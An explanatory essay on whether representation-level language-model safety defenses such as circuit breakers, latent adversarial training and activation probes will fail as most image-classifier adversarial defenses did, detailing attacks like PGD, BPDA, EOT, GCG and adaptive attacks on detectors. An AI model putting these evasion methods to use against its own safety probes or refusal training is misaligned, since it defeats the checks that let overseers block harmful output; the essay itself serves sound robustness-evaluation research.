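# Do representation-level defenses repeat the history of broken adversarial-example defenses?

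## Two kinds of defense and the question that links them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. Most early work concerned image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture a label such as "tabby cat". Between 2015 and 2020, researchers published dozens of defenses with high robustness scores for these classifiers, and other researchers soon broke most of them with attacks designed to defeat them. The computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini says in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024) that he has broken more than 30 published defenses.

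Since 2024, researchers have developed a second family of defenses, this one for language models. These defenses aim to stop a model from producing harmful text by acting on the vectors it computes between reading a request and writing an answer. Some skeptics expect them to repeat the history of broken defenses in image classification. Both families face an opponent who may know how the defense works and who searches for an input that gets around it.

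### How an attack on an image classifier works

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini shows a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. After a change that people can barely see, the classifier labels the photograph "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

Such small changes can have a large effect because an image contains so many numbers. A 224-by-224-pixel color image has about 150,000, and an attacker can nudge each one in whichever direction helps. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this for a linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the right direction shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with $n$, even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$. They argued that deep networks behave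 linearly enough for the same thing to happen. They also got GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, to change its label for a photograph by altering each pixel value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

Fooling a classifier by repainting the whole picture would prove nothing, so researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change an attack may make to an input. For color photographs, a common budget is 8/255 per pixel, which means the attacker may raise or lower each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The budget is meant to keep the image looking the same to a person, so it only makes sense while it is small. Carlini points out that on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat gray, so no classifier can exceed about 10% accuracy on a dataset with ten equally common classes. He found a paper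 at a leading security conference that reported over 60% accuracy at that budget.

The standard way to search within the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). A classifier's loss is a number that rises as its answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss tells the attacker which way to move each pixel to raise it. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

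$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, $L$ the loss and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of changes that the budget permits. The attacker starts from a random point inside the budget, computes the gradient at the current image, and changes every pixel's value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The operator $\Pi$ then resets any pixel value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 8, a pixel that began at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108.

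Mądry and colleagues ran this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Their network had gone through adversarial training, which means it was trained on attacks generated against it as it learned. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single large gradient step, 50.0% under seven PGD steps, and 45.8% under twenty. The network and budget were the same throughout, so the ten-point spread comes from how hard the attacker searched. A robustness score is therefore an upper bound that a better search can only lower. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

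### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access sees the model's weights and gradients, while one with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the attacker also sees the model's scores for each possible output or only the final answer.

Measured robustness depends a good deal on the attacker's access to the network. When Mądry and colleagues computed the seven-step attack on the network itself (a white-box attack), accuracy was 50.0%. When they computed it on an independently trained copy and transferred the altered images, accuracy was 64.2%. With a copy trained only on unaltered images, accuracy was 86.0%, barely below the score with no attack. Someone who saw only that last figure would think the problem nearly solved. This is one reason *On Evaluating Adversarial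 Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends white-box tests. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse.

They also ask for adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the particular defense under test. The reasoning comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the system and keep only a replaceable key secret. An off-the-shelf attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, usually gradient masking, in which a defense makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the wrong outputs reachable. The 2018 name for this is *obfuscated gradients*, which take three forms: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. PGD then fails to find the wrong outputs, and the defense gets a misleadingly high score.

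In his talk, Carlini took a published defense with 92% accuracy on ordinary images and ran its authors' own attack on it. Accuracy on the images tested rose to 100%. He reasoned that if following the gradient in one direction improved the classifier, following it in the opposite direction should make it worse. He changed one character of code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen defenses from leading conferences, even though their developers had tried to test them adaptively. No single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defense is not more robust just because it takes an attacker longer to defeat, such as ten seconds of computing time instead of one.

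### Jailbreaks and internal representations

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a text input that bypasses these safeguards and gets the model to produce harmful content. It is an adversarial example under the definition above, but the attacker's position differs in two ways.

Attacks that elicit harmful text from a language model have no perturbation budget, meaning no limit on how much the attacker can change the input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the picture, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack, and the altered picture has to stay close to the original. Harmful text is unacceptable whatever the input was, so an attacker can use any input, of any length and in any style.

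The search is also harder because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, and gradients are a poor guide to which word to swap for which. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known automated attack, GCG, takes 256,000 model queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimize a string of only 20 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Expert humans routinely do better by trial and error. The closest equivalent to PGD on pixels, as a stress test, is an embedding attack, which optimizes the continuous vectors fed to the model instead of choosing real words. This makes the search smoother, but it requires white-box access and produces vectors that nobody can type into a chat window.

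Those input vectors pass through a stack of layers. An internal representation is the vector of activations a network computes at a given layer and position, so a model with dozens of layers produces dozens of these vectors for every token. Researchers have found that directions in the space of these vectors can correspond to recognizable properties of the text or the model's behavior, including whether the model is about to refuse. A representation-level defense trains, alters or reads internal representations instead of handling only the input or output text. There are three main ways to do this.

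A developer can defend a model by changing how it represents harmful text. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) does this with representation rerouting (RR), the training method behind circuit breakers. The same harmful text is fed to the model in training and to a frozen copy of the original. Where their representations point in similar directions, a penalty pushes the trained model's away from the copy's until the two are at right angles. Another penalty keeps the trained model's representations of harmless text close to the original's. If the training works, a model that begins a harmful answer ends up producing incoherent text or a refusal.

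A developer can instead train against perturbations of the representations. In this form of adversarial training, the attack alters activations at a hidden layer rather than the input, and the model learns to behave safely anyway. If many differently worded jailbreaks have similar internal effects, training against those effects could also protect against wordings that nobody has thought of yet. Goodfellow and colleagues tried perturbing hidden layers in 2014, before work on language-model safety, but networks whose activations had no upper limit learned to make them very large, which left the added perturbation small by comparison.

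The remaining option leaves the model as it is and monitors its representations with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Zou and colleagues trained probes to distinguish activations on harmful responses from those on harmless ones. In one of their two models, the probe read the 16th layer token by token, and the system stopped and returned a refusal if the probe flagged a single token. A probe that flags too readily blocks harmless conversations, so they set the threshold to make false alarms on a sample of ordinary user requests about as common as wrongful refusals by the rerouted model.

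### Counting successes

The score is easy to compute for images because each picture has a correct label. For language models, the usual measure is attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains harmful output, under a stated judge and number of tries. A lot of disagreement comes from the choice of judge and number of tries.

The judge, commonly another language model, decides what counts as harmful output. Rando and colleagues list several ways this goes wrong. Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even when its content is harmless. If an attack draws 40 non-refusals from 100 requests and only 15 contain anything harmful, the ASR is 40% under such a judge and 15% under one that counts only harmful answers. This matters for rerouting because a rerouted model may produce gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. The text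 that defeats the model can also confuse the judge, which then marks a successful attack as a failure. And a defense that filters outputs with something very similar to the judge will score almost perfectly, even if it does nothing else well. Zou and colleagues used the classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and attacks, and checked its verdicts by hand.

The number of tries can matter even more. Suppose an attack succeeds on a given request 5% of the time and, as a simplification, that the tries are independent. The ASR is then 5% for one try, $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, for ten, and about 92% for fifty. All three figures are correct, but comparing one defense's ASR after one try with another's after fifty would be misleading.

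Averaging results over several attacks raises a similar problem. If ten attacks each succeed on five out of 100 requests, with no overlap, their average ASR is 5%, yet at least one attack succeeds on half of the requests. Image researchers settled on the stricter measure. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced the AutoAttack test suite, counts an image as broken if any one of four attacks succeeds on it. Zou and colleagues report the ASR for each attack and the average. That is a reasonable way to show how a defense handles different methods, but an attacker who can try all of them will do better than the average.

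### The question

In his talk, Carlini warned an audience of alignment researchers to expect "the repeat of what happened in adversarial machine learning, but worse". He said he could tell within two days whether a defense for an image classifier worked, but he did not think anyone in the world could do that for a language model. He allowed that text might be easier to defend, because an attacker has far fewer dimensions to search, but he worried that nobody would be able to tell.

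That warning combines two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the published robustness scores are inflated, meaning that an adaptive attack under the same threat model (the stated goals, knowledge and powers of the attacker) would reach a much higher ASR. The second is whether the underlying idea fails, meaning that an attacker could still elicit harmful output however well developers implement the idea.

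A defense's score can be badly inflated even if the idea behind it has some value. If a paper reports an attack success rate of 5%, a re-test finds 50%, and the rate for the undefended model is 95%, the reported score was wrong but the defense still lowers the rate. A score can also be accurate within a limited claim while the idea fails more broadly. Zou and colleagues limit their claim to single-turn conversations, so their score could be accurate even if the defense fails over a longer exchange. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack counts as a break only if it stays within the defense's stated threat model, which is the right rule for deciding whether a score was inflated. Deciding whether the idea fails also requires testing attacks outside that threat model and checking whether repaired versions resist attacks.

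In reply to the charge that the idea fails, Zou and colleagues argue that the internal representation a model uses to produce harmful output is independent of the attack that elicits that output. They conclude that a defender has to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs and can ignore the endless variety of inputs. The defender of an image classifier has no such fixed target, because no label is harmful in itself.

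## Gradient masking, from defensive distillation to the 2018 obfuscated-gradients paper

Defensive distillation is an early case of gradient masking, and it is easy to follow because the masking comes from a single number that developers set high during training and low during use. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) adapted the defense from ordinary distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one.

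### How defensive distillation hides the gradient

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. With two classes and logits of 5 and 0, the probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7% at $T=1$, but 51.2% and 48.8% at $T=100$.

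Papernot and colleagues first train a network at a high temperature and record the probabilities it assigns to each training image. They then train a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities instead of the plain labels. They set the temperature back to 1 when the second network is put into use. They reasoned that probabilities carry more information than labels. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1", and a network trained on those numbers would be less likely to become overconfident. They expected a smoother classifier whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, which would leave an attacker with only small gradients to follow.

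Defensive distillation looked excellent in tests against an attack that makes large changes to as many as 112 pixels per image to reach a wrong class chosen in advance. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% at $T=100$. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients also shrank. On CIFAR-10 their average size was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of 10,000 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel once in the direction of the gradient.

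The change of temperature makes the gradients that small. During training at $T=100$, the softmax divides every logit by 100, but training still favors confident answers, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger. Suppose an ordinary network separates the correct class from its only rival by a logit gap of 5, which gives the rival a probability of 0.67%. The distilled network needs a gap of 500 to reach the same probability in training, since 500/100 is 5. Once the temperature returns to 1, the rival's probability becomes $1/(1+e^{500})$, or about $10^{-217}$. That is too small for the 32-bit numbers these networks use, so the computer stores a zero. The slope of the softmax in this two-class case is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.007 for the ordinary network and computes to exactly zero for the distilled one, so an attack that follows the gradient gets no direction from it.

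The larger logits don't make the distilled network harder to fool. They are 100 times larger, but they also change about 100 times faster as the pixels change, so roughly the same perturbation that closes a logit gap of 5 in the ordinary network can close a gap of 500 in the distilled one.

### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, confirmed that the logits had grown. The average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at $T=100$. They repaired the attack mainly by dividing the logits by $T$ before computing the gradient. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the rescaled network gives every image the same label as the distilled network, and an adversarial example for one also fools the other.

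With that modest change and a slightly different rule for choosing pixels, the attack reached the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images, up from 0.45%, and altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, though Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison isn't entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

Their longer paper replaced the attack's objective. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimize a quantity computed from the logits directly:

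$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$ for the altered image $x'$, and $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The value is positive while some other class leads, and the search lowers it until $t$ leads by a margin of $\kappa$. The formula doesn't use the softmax, so nothing rounds to zero. They built three attacks this way. One minimizes the number of pixels changed, another the Euclidean distance from the original, and the third the largest change to any pixel. All three succeeded on 100% of the distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 images tested.

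They counted an attack as successful no matter how much it changed the image, so the distances matter as much as the success rates. For a randomly chosen wrong class on MNIST, distillation raised the average largest pixel change only from 0.16 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, it nearly doubled the average Euclidean distance, from 0.33 to 0.60. That is a larger improvement than their own summary ("almost no value") suggests, but far less protection than a 5% success rate implied.

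They also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. The older attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the new Euclidean attack, the correlation between temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example it found was −0.05, so higher temperatures had defeated only the older attack.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients, by computing adversarial examples on an ordinary network and testing them on the distilled one. When they required a large enough margin ($\kappa = 40$), every example transferred. A margin of 20 was enough between two ordinary networks, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but didn't prevent it. The fast gradient sign method kept failing on distilled networks even after they divided the logits by $T$, and they said they didn't know why. A year later,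 *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could now evade the original method, connected it with gradient masking, and proposed a variant.

### Nine defenses at one conference

By 2018 most developers tested against repeated-step attacks such as PGD, and several new defenses seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested the defenses in all nine papers accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, under each paper's own threat model.

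| Defense | Form of obfuscation | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under the 2018 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 Euclidean | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 0% |
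| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 per pixel | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 Euclidean | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 per pixel | 15% |

A per-pixel budget of 0.031 is 8/256, almost the same as the common 8/255. Some developers also combined their defense with adversarial training, but the table gives the result for the defense alone.

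Gradients shatter when part of the defense has no usable derivative, either because its output changes in jumps or because numerical errors corrupt the derivative. They become stochastic when the defense makes random choices at each classification, so a gradient computed for one set of choices is wrong for the next. They vanish or explode when the defense runs a network many times, feeding each output into the next run, because the gradient is then a product of many factors and tends to shrink toward zero or become extremely large.

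### Approximating the backward pass

Bit-depth reduction, one of the input transformations at the conference, rounds every pixel to a coarser scale before the image reaches the classifier, and this rounding may remove a small perturbation. Suppose the quantizer rounds values between 0 and 255 to the nearest multiple of 32. A pixel at 108 becomes 96, and so do pixels at 107 and 109. The quantizer's slope is therefore zero at 108, as it is almost everywhere, so by the chain rule the classifier's gradient with respect to the original pixel is also zero.

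But the quantizer can also magnify a perturbation. Just above 112, its output jumps from 96 to 128. An attacker with a budget of 8 can move the pixel from 108 to 113, and this change of 5 becomes a change of 32 in the classifier's input. If pixel values are spread evenly, about half of them lie within 8 of such a jump, so the attacker has many useful changes available and lacks only a gradient to find them.

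Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) supplies one. On the forward pass, the attacker runs the real defense: quantize the image, classify the result, compute the loss. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces the quantizer with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For a quantizer $g$, whose output is always close to its input, the simplest choice is the identity function, which has a slope of 1. For a classifier $f$ and a current image $\hat{x}$, this gives

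$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the quantized image and applies it to the original pixels. Suppose the gradient for our pixel is positive and each step is 2. The pixel moves from 108 to 110 to 112, while its quantized value stays at 96. At 114 the quantized value jumps to 128, and the attacker computes the next gradient at the new quantized image. Because these gradients are approximate, the attack usually needs more steps than one with exact gradients.

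The attacker has to keep the real defense in the forward pass, because an attacker who uses the smooth substitute in both the forward and backward passes is searching for errors in a different classifier. When Athalye and colleagues did this, the attack failed completely on PixelDefend and was many times less effective on thermometer encoding.

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of bits. With ten levels, for instance, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers reported 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 for the encoding alone and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. BPDA, using a ramp in place of each sudden step, reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Plain adversarial training without the encoding kept close to 50% under the same budget, so adding the encoding had made adversarial training less effective. The developers had trained the combined model on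 a weaker attack, and this training did not make it robust to stronger ones.

PixelDefend uses a generative model, trained to produce realistic images, to replace each input with a more probable image nearby. Its developers reported 46% accuracy and dismissed an attack on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. BPDA avoided both problems by leaving the replacement procedure out of the gradient calculation, and it reduced accuracy to 9%.

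### Averaging over randomness

A random defense can mislead an attacker who takes one gradient at face value. Suppose that raising a pixel by one unit raises the loss by 3 on half of the random draws and lowers it by 1 on the rest. Raising the pixel helps the attacker on average, with a mean gain of 1, but any single draw has an even chance of pointing the wrong way. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) deals with this by maximizing the average loss. Since the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients,

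$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right],$$

the attacker can draw several random transformations $t$ from the defense's own distribution $\mathcal{T}$, compute a gradient for each, and average them before taking a step.

An attack on a randomized defense needs only a sample of the possible random transformations, as the case of random resizing and padding shows. This defense enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size below 331 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Its developers ran their strongest attack on a small fixed set of combinations, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. They called an attack on many more combinations "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues sampled combinations at each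 step of their attack and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some activations in every layer of the network to zero. Its developers had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used an attack with multiple steps, averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step, and reduced accuracy to 0%.

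The attackers also used a change of variables against vanishing and exploding gradients, and tested it on Defense-GAN. This defense uses a generator network that draws digits. It finds the generator's closest match to an image and classifies the match instead. The attackers searched directly among images that the generator can draw and found adversarial examples that needed only 1.46 times as much distortion as an attack on the unprotected classifier. A perfect version of the defense would leave these images unchanged and fail every time. The actual search is imprecise and shifts the images slightly, which was enough to spoil the attack. A second attack, which used BPDA against the actual defense, succeeded on 45% of images. This was the one partial break, and the defense's remaining robustness comes from errors in its search.

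### The two defenses that held

Adversarial training held up under attack because it doesn't hide the gradient. PGD runs normally on an adversarially trained network and finds errors in some images, and a better search finds only a few more. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack, in line with the figures Mądry and colleagues had reported. Mądry and colleagues had also run every check for masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

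Cascade adversarial training, which trains a second network partly on attacks computed against a first, was a weak defense, but the claim made for it was accurate. Its developers had attacked it properly and claimed only 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015, and the re-test found 15%. The network of Mądry and colleagues keeps over 70% at that budget. Athalye and colleagues also note that adversarial training itself was hard to carry out on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that training on one kind of perturbation gives limited protection against others.

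### Warning signs of a faulty evaluation

Several papers whose defenses were broken contained results that a competent attack could not have produced. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single large step, because it can correct its direction along the way. If the single step does better, the longer search has probably become stuck. Trying 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.

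A white-box attack should also succeed at least as often as a black-box one. In the thermometer-encoding paper, adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%, which was evidence that the white-box attack was failing.

Another check is to increase the perturbation budget. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so accuracy under attack should fall as the budget grows. With an unlimited budget, an attack should succeed every time, because the attacker can replace the image with any other. In the Defense-GAN paper, an unlimited attack succeeded on 30% of images for the most vulnerable model and under 5% for the strongest. A similarly unlimited attack on local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector that compares an image's activations with those of its neighbors, had a 0% success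 rate. Athalye and colleagues then fooled the detector with adversarial examples computed without taking it into account. It classified 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

A reader can derive the 10% ceiling at a budget of 0.5 without running anything. No pixel value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from the midpoint, so an attacker can give the classifier the same mid-gray picture every time. If it answers "3", it is right only for the images that started as 3s, which make up one-tenth of a dataset with ten equally common classes. Answering at random doesn't help. A classifier that gives class $c$ with probability $q_c$ has an expected accuracy of

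$$\sum_{c=1}^{10} q_c \cdot \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{10},$$

because the probabilities sum to 1. A smarter attack can only push accuracy lower, so 10% is the ceiling for any classifier with any defense.

Carlini used this bound to reject the claim of over 60% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. He also found a stranger claim in a paper from the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which reported that attackers with a budget of 2.5 succeeded only about 30% of the time, even though a budget of 1 already lets an attacker swap any image for any other.

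These checks can only show that an evaluation is wrong. An evaluation can pass all of them and still rest on a weak attack.

### Thirteen more defenses, and a failure in 2024

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses that developers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to one-third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen defenses and showed how an adaptive attack can still miss a defense's weaknesses.

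One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, obscured gradients on purpose. It keeps the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the input can alter which activations are kept and make the output jump. Its developers claimed 13.1% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 for the defense alone and 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step. This smooths out the network's jumps much as EOT smooths out random draws, although the network isn't random. Accuracy fell to 0% and 0.16%, respectively, so a defense had again undone the benefit of adversarial training.

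The Odds Are Odd, which proposed another defense, tested it with the right technique but the wrong objective. Its detector adds noise to an image and flags it if the logits shift more than they normally do. PGD tends to produce images that the classifier labels with unusual confidence, while attacks that look for the smallest change produce images right beside a decision boundary, where noise easily flips the label. The detector catches both. The paper's own attack added EOT to PGD, which made the altered images stable under noise but left them overconfident. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's. The detector caught 17% of these attacks with one source of noise and 10% with ten, compared with the claimed 71.4%. When they also averaged the new objective over the noise, it caught none, which was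 below its rate of false alarms on ordinary images. The original evaluation reported few results but otherwise contained no clear warning sign.

Some of the failures were closer to accidents. A defense based on error-correcting codes passed its outputs through $\log(\exp(y))$, which is mathematically equal to $y$ but makes the gradients numerically unstable, much as defensive distillation's large logits had done. Attacks succeeded once that step was removed. A defense that relied on random sampling misclassified unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the defense misclassified it.

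Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for these attacks, and they conclude that the problem was how developers tested their defenses. Most of the thirteen defenses gave no measurable improvement over an undefended classifier. The researchers don't claim that the underlying ideas have no merit, only that the evidence for them wasn't good enough. The developers of one defense didn't reply, but all the others accepted that the attacks worked.

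Four years later, Carlini described a defense accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Its developers reported 83% accuracy on unaltered images and 94% under attack. They explained that the defense improves its inputs by removing noise. Carlini replied that, if so, leaving the images unaltered would be a stronger attack than the one they had used.

The cause was a bug in the evaluation code, which applied BPDA to a part of the defense that didn't need it. Carlini fixed the bug by changing one line, and accuracy fell to 0%. The developers then added a component that their paper had not described, which rounds pixel values like the quantizer above. This time the evaluation left out BPDA where it was needed, and changing one line broke the defense again. The developers released a third version with further undocumented changes, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line.

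## Detectors that read an image classifier's hidden layers

Even when a classifier can't label an altered image correctly, a defender might still detect the alteration and reject the image, which looks easier than recovering the right label. Researchers proposed ten detectors for altered images in seven papers within about a year, and Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested all ten in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Three of the ten used activations from the classifier's hidden layers, so image researchers were building representation-level defenses years before anyone tried them on language models.

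### What the three detectors assumed

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to an inner layer of a trained classifier. They made an adversarial example from every training image and trained the detector to tell the altered images from the originals. This only works if perturbations resemble one another enough for a small network to learn the pattern. The researchers suggested that they might, because natural images fill a thin region of the space of possible images, the data manifold, and an attack pushes an image off it toward a nearby class boundary. On CIFAR-10, the detector was right more than 80% of the time against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Half of the test images were altered, so guessing would have scored 50%.

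Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, used simple statistics from an image classifier's convolutional layers to detect adversarial images. Each of these layers slides small filters across an image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Li and Li took the minimum, maximum and quartiles of each filter's responses, along with a measure of how far the responses strayed from their usual pattern, and fed these to a chain of linear classifiers, one per layer. They assumed that adversarial and natural images come from different distributions and that these statistics would show the difference. On ImageNet photographs, the chain was right 83% of the time with one image classifier and 91% with another.

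An earlier version of their detector, which looked at directions in which natural images hardly vary, was over 99% accurate. They dropped it after realizing that an attacker who knew about it could remove the traces it relied on. They expected the final version to hold up because its statistics have no usable gradient, which amounts to relying on gradient masking.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, also assumed that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, and they looked for the gap in the last hidden layer, where they expected each class to form a simpler shape than it does in pixels. Their score for an image $x$ that the classifier labels $t$ is

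$$\hat{K}(x, X_t) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of activations in that layer, $X_t$ is the set of training images of class $t$, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. A real 7 should land among the training 7s and score high. A 3 that an attacker has altered to pass for a 7 should land in emptier territory and score low. They combined this density score with a second one, described below, and reported an area under the curve of 92.6% on MNIST. That is the chance that the detector finds a random adversarial image more suspicious than a random clean or noisy one.

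### What was left under attack

Carlini and Wagner first attacked the classifier without taking the detector into account. They used their Euclidean attack from the work on distillation, which they considered stronger than any other published attack. When a detector did well enough to justify it, they then attacked the classifier and detector together. The table lists average Euclidean distances from the original image, first for the unprotected classifier and then for the protected one.

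| Detector | Dataset | Attack unaware of the detector | Attack aware of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on an inner layer | CIFAR-10 | Detector catches 81%, with 28% false alarms | Attack succeeds; distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Convolutional statistics (first stage) | MNIST | Detector catches 62%, with 37% false alarms | Not run |
| Convolutional statistics (first stage) | CIFAR-10 | Detector catches 56%, with 40% false alarms | Not run |
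| Last-layer density | MNIST | Detector works | Attack succeeds; distance rises from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Last-layer density | CIFAR-10 | Detector fails | Not run |

A false alarm is a natural image that the detector flags. If ten images in a thousand are altered, a detector with the rates in the top row catches about eight of them and also flags 277 natural ones. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that the same detector catches 99% of images from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, so its apparent strength came mostly from the choice of attack.

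They attacked the classifier and detector together by merging the two into a single classifier, $G$, with one extra class for "adversarial". The ordinary classes keep their logits. If $m$ is the largest of these and $d$ is the detector's logit, which is positive when it flags the image, the extra class gets a logit of $m(1+d)$. For example, if $m$ is 10, the extra class gets 15 and wins when $d$ is 0.5, but gets 8 and loses when $d$ is −0.2. An image that $G$ puts in an ordinary but wrong class has therefore fooled both networks, and a standard attack on $G$ can find one. The altered images were 34% farther from the originals than before, but people still couldn't tell them apart.

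Attackers didn't need the detector's weights either. Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors on separate halves of the data and attacked one of them. Of the resulting images, 84% also fooled the other, and 98% did so when they allowed 28% more distortion. (The paper attributes these two figures to MNIST, although its other results for this detector are on CIFAR-10.)

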